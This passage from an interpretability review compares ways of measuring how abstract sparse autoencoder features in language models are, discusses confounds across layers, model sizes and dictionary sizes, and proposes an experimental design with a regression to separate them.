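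The separate contributions do reveal it, but some are negative, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dropping the negative values would allow an entropy calculation, but the result would describe which tokens raise the total rather than which tokens the feature fires on, so it would not be comparable with the values for token-level dictionaries.

FNL has a related problem with chunk-level features. It can still be calculated, because the activation has a derivative with respect to every input vector. But each token in the chunk contributes directly to the average, so the influence is likely to be spread over many positions even if the feature represents only a common word.

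## How the measures differ, and how to compare layers, models and dictionary sizes

The measures of abstractness score different things, and the studies behind them varied different factors. In the table below, "varied" means that a study compared several layers, models or dictionary sizes. It did not necessarily keep the other two factors constant.

| Measure | Study | What it scores | Chance baseline | Layer | Model | Dictionary size |
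|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token fraction | Sainsbury and colleagues | a feature | none | varied | fixed | fixed |
| Single-token fraction | *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | a feature | none | varied | varied | varied in GPT-2 |
| Token concentration and injection | Ma and colleagues | a feature | text without inserted tokens | varied | varied | fixed in Gemma 3 |
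| Token entropy | Heap and colleagues | a feature | models with random weights | varied | varied | grew with the model |
| Overlap between translations | Lindsey and colleagues | a pair of texts | unrelated paragraphs | varied | two models | separate dictionaries |
| Overlap between scripts, wordings and languages | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | a pair of texts | unrelated sentences, except for wording | varied | varied | varied in one model |
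| Paraphrase invariance | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | a feature | unrelated sentences | varied | one model in the main results | fixed |
| Feature nonlocality (FNL) | Lin and colleagues | a feature | none, but the whole residual stream gives a reference value | varied | varied | no controlled comparison |
| Concept level, by a judge | Wang and colleagues | a feature | none | fixed | fixed | fixed |

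### Where the measures disagree

Three made-up features show why one measure can't replace another. A synonym feature fires equally often on "huge", "vast", "enormous" and "immense" in English text, whatever the context. A comma feature fires on every comma in English, French and German. A volcano feature fires throughout passages about volcanoes in all three languages. The volcano feature's activation is spread evenly over 200 vocabulary entries, and 32 positions in the text influence it equally.

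For invariance, suppose the synonym feature fires on 60% of rewordings and 2% of unrelated texts, the comma feature on 90% and 70%, and the volcano feature on 95% and 1%.

| Measure | Synonyms | Comma | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token? | no | yes | no |
| Token entropy | 1.39 nats | 0 | 5.30 nats |
| Spread across the three languages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase invariance | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
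| FNL | 0 | 0 | 5 bits |
| Judge | uncertain | surface form | concept |

The volcano feature comes first or ties for first on every measure, but the order of the other two varies. Token entropy and invariance rank the synonym feature above the comma feature, language spread reverses that order, and FNL doesn't distinguish them. A judge could call the synonym feature concrete or abstract, because both "contains one of these four words" and "describes something very large" fit it.

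Because the measures disagree, the choice of measure can change which dictionary looks more abstract. Suppose dictionary A has 40 features like the comma feature and 60 like the volcano feature, while all 100 features in dictionary B are like the synonym feature. The single-token fraction is 40% in A and 0% in B, so B looks more abstract. But A has higher averages for language spread (1 against 0), FNL (3 bits against 0) and token entropy (3.18 nats against 1.39).

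Among real features, similar directions are a better guide to FNL than similar labels. Lin and colleagues found that the feature about quality and suitability in Gemma 2 2B scores 1.5 bits. The three features with the most similar directions score between 1.4 and 1.6 bits, while the three with the most similar labels score between 3.9 and 4.5.

### Comparing layers

Comparing layers of one model keeps the tokenizer and the model's training data constant. But each layer usually has its own SAE, and these SAEs can differ in L0, reconstruction error and the number of features that ever fire.

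When an SAE is trained with a sparsity penalty, its L0 can change with depth even if the settings stay the same. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reports that activation vectors get longer in later layers. If every vector doubles in length, the reconstruction error grows fourfold but the penalty doubles, so activating extra features is more likely to lower the total loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses TopK partly because it sets L0 directly.

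L0 can affect how closely features seem tied to tokens. Gao and colleagues tried to describe features of GPT-2 with short token patterns. They cut each activating text down to the shortest ending that still activated the feature, then replaced the tokens that made no difference with wildcards. These patterns generally worked best for dictionaries with many features and few active at a time (a low L0). A layer whose SAE has a low L0 could therefore look less abstract than another layer even if the model's representations are equally abstract at both.

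Dictionaries with the same L0 can have different reconstruction errors. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that later layers of image models were harder to reconstruct at a given sparsity. Their features nevertheless matched labelled visual concepts better, so a higher error doesn't mean that the features are less meaningful. But the dictionary leaves out more of the activation when the error is higher, and the missing part could be more or less abstract than the rest.

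The number of working features also depends on L0. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, trained SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. With TopK, 81% of the features were inactive at an L0 of 10, 43% at 32 and 26% at 64. At those rates, a dictionary of 10,000 features would have 5,700 working ones at an L0 of 32 and 7,400 at 64. Better training can reduce the share of inactive features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features in which only 7% were inactive.

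Late layers pose a further problem because they turn ideas back into words, which can lower a measure of abstractness there. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* reports some evidence of this shift in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Among features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, the share whose Claude Sonnet labels did not describe content rose from 27.0% at layer 40 to 45.2% at layer 53 of 62. With Gemini labels for nearly the same features, the share rose only from 21.4% to 29.7%, so the size of the change depends heavily on which model writes the labels.

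Researchers can remove differences between SAEs by training a single SAE on all layers, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* does. Every layer then shares the same dictionary, and layers differ only in which features fire. However, a feature often fires at different layers for different tokens, so researchers would have to score it separately at each layer where it fires.

Neighbouring layers also share features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappear across random seeds are much more likely to have a match in the next layer than those that don't. Results from 12 layers of one model are therefore weaker evidence than results from 12 independent models.

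### Comparing models

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, which affects both the variety of tokens a feature fires on and how much text fits in a fixed token window. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, the English sentences in the Serbian study average 1.24 tokens per word, compared with 2.26 for Serbian in Cyrillic, so a window of 128 tokens holds about 103 English words but 57 Serbian ones. Similarly, if two models split the same English text into different numbers of tokens, an FNL comparison with equal token windows would give one of them more text.

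It is also unclear what counts as the same dictionary size for a small and a large model. A researcher could give both the same number of features, but Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error with L0 fixed at 32. Or they could give both the same number of features per residual stream dimension. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* used a ratio of 64 and an L0 of 32 for every model, but the SAEs left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in five Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

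Published comparisons often change several factors at once. *ScopeSAE* reports that the number of interpretable features grows from 433 in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 14,022 in a Llama model with 8 billion. The study also raised the number of active features with the size of the residual stream, and the two models come from different families. Model size may explain part of the growth, but these figures can't show how much.

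*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* fits a curve to the share of single-token features in three models. The share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, which would mean a drop of about 69% for a model ten times as large. The paper describes the fit as a summary of three data points that cannot establish the shape of the curve. The tests for single-token features also differed between GPT-2 and Gemma 2, which may explain part of the fall.

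In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) matched features of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to those of Pythia, a transformer with 70 million. Mamba has no attention and instead carries a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. The researchers ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, using the same tokenizer, and matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest overlap in the tokens on which the two fire.

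Almost all the Mamba features (99.98%) counted as aligned, meaning their best overlap was above 0.35. But the highest value was only 0.41, and the threshold was chosen after the range of results was known. There was also no baseline of random feature pairs. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens would overlap by about 0.35, so a high score could result from features firing very often.

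The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, which Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. One Mamba feature fires on times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest Pythia match fires only after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated things, but a smaller dictionary could have the same effect because it has fewer features to divide among the same patterns. Training SAEs of equal size on both models would help decide between these explanations.

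### Comparing dictionary sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE stitching to separate feature splitting from the appearance of new features. This method moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained at the same layer, then measures how the reconstruction changes.

If adding a feature lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represents much of that information, so the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction feature, and it has to replace similar features instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they use the features' directions as a shortcut. A feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the larger SAE counts as novel if

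$$\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{e}_j) < \theta,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the directions in the smaller SAE. The threshold $\theta$ was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2. For example, if a new feature for earthquakes has a cosine of at most 0.3 with any feature in the smaller SAE, it is novel. If a feature for San Francisco's restaurants has a cosine of 0.9 with an older "San Francisco" feature, it is a reconstruction feature.

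At layer 8 of GPT-2, Leask and colleagues expanded a dictionary from 768 features to 12,288 in four doublings. Adding novel features raised L0, while swapping groups of reconstruction features lowered it on average. Both steps usually reduced the reconstruction error.

Some reconstruction features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one. Suppose a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger SAE might instead have nine features, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. The dictionary would represent nothing new, but each feature would be narrower. FNL could still rise, because recognising a blue square requires two words. A larger dictionary can therefore look less abstract when measured by breadth but more abstract when measured by dependence on context.

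Scoring novel and reconstruction features separately would show why an average changes. Otherwise, a fall in average token entropy could mean either that broad features have split or that the dictionary has kept them and added features for rare words.

The share of single-token features can rise with dictionary size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that the share in GPT-2 rises from 0.8% in dictionaries with 3,072 features to 1.48% in those with 24,576. A dictionary eight times as large therefore has about 15 times as many single-token features. The number of other features also grows almost eightfold, because they make up about 99% of the dictionary at either size.

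Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries keep many of the features of smaller ones. Their theory assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. It predicts that, with suitable sparsity, small SAEs find the most common of these and larger ones add rarer features. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary.

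They also found that some broad features disappear at intermediate sizes and return in larger dictionaries. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes. The effect of dictionary size on breadth may therefore change direction as dictionaries grow, and comparing only two sizes could miss this.

These results seem to support the idea of basic features more than those of Leask and colleagues do, but the studies used different models. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, while GPT-2 produces one for each token. Features that represent single tokens are probably much less common in the embedding models. Even if the 70% held for GPT-2, these persistent features would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so its average would depend almost entirely on the others.

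How much a dictionary changes with size can also depend on the layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) matched features between SAEs of two sizes in models of molecules. At layer 1, more than 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary twice as large. At layers 3 to 5, average similarity was a less reliable indicator of how many features had a match that close.

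Checking which features fire together is not enough to track how a broad feature splits. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" that was weakly active whenever another feature fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". A test based on firing alone therefore counted the political feature as a more specific version of the time feature. The paper adds a test that checks whether both features' directions resemble the direction of the specific concept, and this test correctly rejected the pair.

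Comparing features by direction alone is not enough either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles. Studies of dictionary size should therefore report both how similar the features' directions are and how much their firing overlaps. Directions in different models have no common coordinates, so researchers usually compare features between models by where they fire.

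### Counting features and weighting them

A fraction can rise because one group grows faster than another, even if both grow. Suppose a dictionary grows from 1,000 to 2,000 features:

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token features | 300 | 900 |
| Multi-token features | 700 | 1,100 |
| Single-token fraction | 30% | 45% |

The larger dictionary has 400 more multi-token features, but they make up a smaller fraction of its total. It is useful to report both, since the count measures how many abstract features the SAE found and the fraction measures how likely a randomly chosen feature is to be abstract.

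Counting every feature equally also gives a feature for a rare surname the same importance as one that fires in every paragraph. An alternative is to weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation over all tokens. If $w_i$ is the energy of feature $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 for a single-token feature and 0 for any other, the weighted fraction is

$$F = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

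(This assumes that all the features' directions have the same length. Otherwise the activations first have to be rescaled.)

Suppose every feature in the smaller dictionary has an energy of 1, so the weighted fraction is also 30%. The larger dictionary keeps these features and adds 600 single-token features with an energy of 0.1 each and 400 multi-token features with an energy of 0.5 each. Single-token features then account for 360 of the total energy of 1,260, or 29%. The plain fraction rises from 30% to 45%, while the weighted fraction falls from 30% to 29%.

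Suvorikova and colleagues show that this choice matters in real dictionaries, though they measured how much dictionaries differ, not how abstract they are. They compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Their method moves each feature's share of the energy to features in the other dictionary, with a larger penalty for moves between features that rarely fire together. The total penalty measures how different the dictionaries are.

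In GPT-2 and two other models, the strongest features, which together had half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the total cost. The weakest features had a tenth of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40%. An unweighted average therefore gives weak features a lot of influence, and dictionaries from different seeds also disagree most about these features, relative to the features' energy.

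However, energy weighting depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared a very small model's dictionaries on stories about animals and stories about families, and the dictionaries differed more on the family stories. The SAEs were the same for both sets of stories, but about 64% of the increase in difference came from changes in the features' weights.

A feature with little energy can also have a large effect on the model's output. Olmo and colleagues found that the effect of changing GPT-2's activations can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. Counting features equally suits a description of the dictionary's contents, while weighting by energy suits a description of what the dictionary uses to reconstruct a particular text.

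### A design that separates the three factors

To separate the effects of layer, model size and dictionary size, a study could train an SAE for every combination of the three. The Pythia models would suit this because they share a tokenizer and training text. Three model sizes, five relative depths from 10% to 90%, and three dictionary sizes make 45 combinations. With three random seeds each, the study would need 135 SAEs, plus another 135 for versions of the models with random weights. The experiment would be large but not unrealistic, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs per layer to compare the layers of GPT-2.

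All the SAEs should have the same L0, training text and method for preventing inactive features. Matching L0 still leaves differences in error, as the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries shows. For $n$ features and an L0 of $k$, the error is about

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} .$$

With 32 active features, the error is about 0.47 for a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.36 for one of about a million. The larger dictionary would need only about 8 active features to match the smaller one's error. Comparing dictionaries at equal L0 (the number of active features) is therefore a very different experiment from comparing them at equal error. Repeating part of the design at equal error would show whether the conclusions depend on matching L0.

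Every measure should use the same features, for example 500 from each dictionary. Feature-set overlap describes pairs of texts, so paraphrase invariance would have to replace it when scoring individual features. The evaluation text should also be the same, because even FNL, which ranks features fairly consistently across corpora, is somewhat higher on mathematics problems than on Python code.

Larger dictionaries have more rare features, so the features being compared should also fire about equally often. One way to do this is to sort features into bands by firing rate, then sample the same number of features from each band and the same number of firings from each feature. But this removes part of the effect of dictionary size, since the additional rare features are part of that effect. A second, fully random sample would describe the dictionary as a whole, and the difference between the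 two samples would show how much rare features contribute.

Several seeds are necessary because training can add more uncertainty than the choice of documents. With five seeds, Suvorikova and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.0038 from variation between seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

For each measure, let $y$ be the average over a dictionary's sampled features, minus the average for the matching model with random weights. Let $L$ be the relative depth minus 0.5. Let $M$ be the number of doublings in model size relative to the middle model, and $D$ the number of doublings in dictionary size relative to the middle dictionary. A simple regression is

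$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_M M + \beta_D D + \beta_{LM} LM + \beta_{LD} LD + \beta_{MD} MD + \beta_{LMD} LMD + \varepsilon .$$

| Term | What a positive value would show, if a higher $y$ means more abstract |
|---|---|
| $\beta_L$ | deeper layers are more abstract, at the middle model and dictionary size |
| $\beta_M$ | larger models are more abstract, at the middle depth and dictionary size |
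| $\beta_D$ | larger dictionaries are more abstract, at the middle depth and model size |
| $\beta_{LM}$ | the trend with depth is more strongly upward in larger models |
| $\beta_{LD}$ | the trend with depth is more strongly upward in larger dictionaries |
| $\beta_{MD}$ | a larger dictionary raises abstractness more, or lowers it less, in larger models |
| $\beta_{LMD}$ | the interaction between depth and dictionary size is more positive in larger models |

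The remaining term, $\varepsilon$, covers differences between seeds and anything else the model leaves out. Each dictionary should count as one observation, because treating its 500 features as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are. An $L^2$ term would also help, because a straight line can't describe measures that peak in the middle layers, such as overlap between translations.

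A study that doesn't vary model size and dictionary size separately can get the direction of the model's effect wrong. Suppose that doubling the model size raises token entropy by 0.10 nats, and doubling the dictionary size lowers it by 0.15. If a study doubles both, entropy falls by 0.05 nats, and larger models appear to have less abstract features. Adding more model sizes wouldn't help, because $M$ and $D$ would still rise together. The study has to include large models with small dictionaries and small models with large ones.

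### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to measure abstractness across every combination of layer, model and dictionary size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* comes close. It measures overlap at every layer of three Gemma 3 models, with the same dictionary size and a similarly low L0, so readers can compare the effects of layer and model size. It also compares dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 features at every layer of the largest model. But it doesn't test the larger dictionaries on the smaller models, so it can't show whether the effect of dictionary size depends on model size.

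*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares layers, models and dictionary sizes using a more direct measure of token dependence, but it varies dictionary size only in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also compare all three, but they measure how reproducible features are. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* varies the size of both the Pythia model and the dictionary, and measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over layers.

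Heap and colleagues' study of token entropy may be the easiest to extend. It already has five Pythia models with the same tokenizer, a fixed L0, many layers and versions with random weights. The main addition would be measuring token entropy at several dictionary sizes for every model. Training more seeds and scoring the same features for invariance and FNL would complete most of the design.
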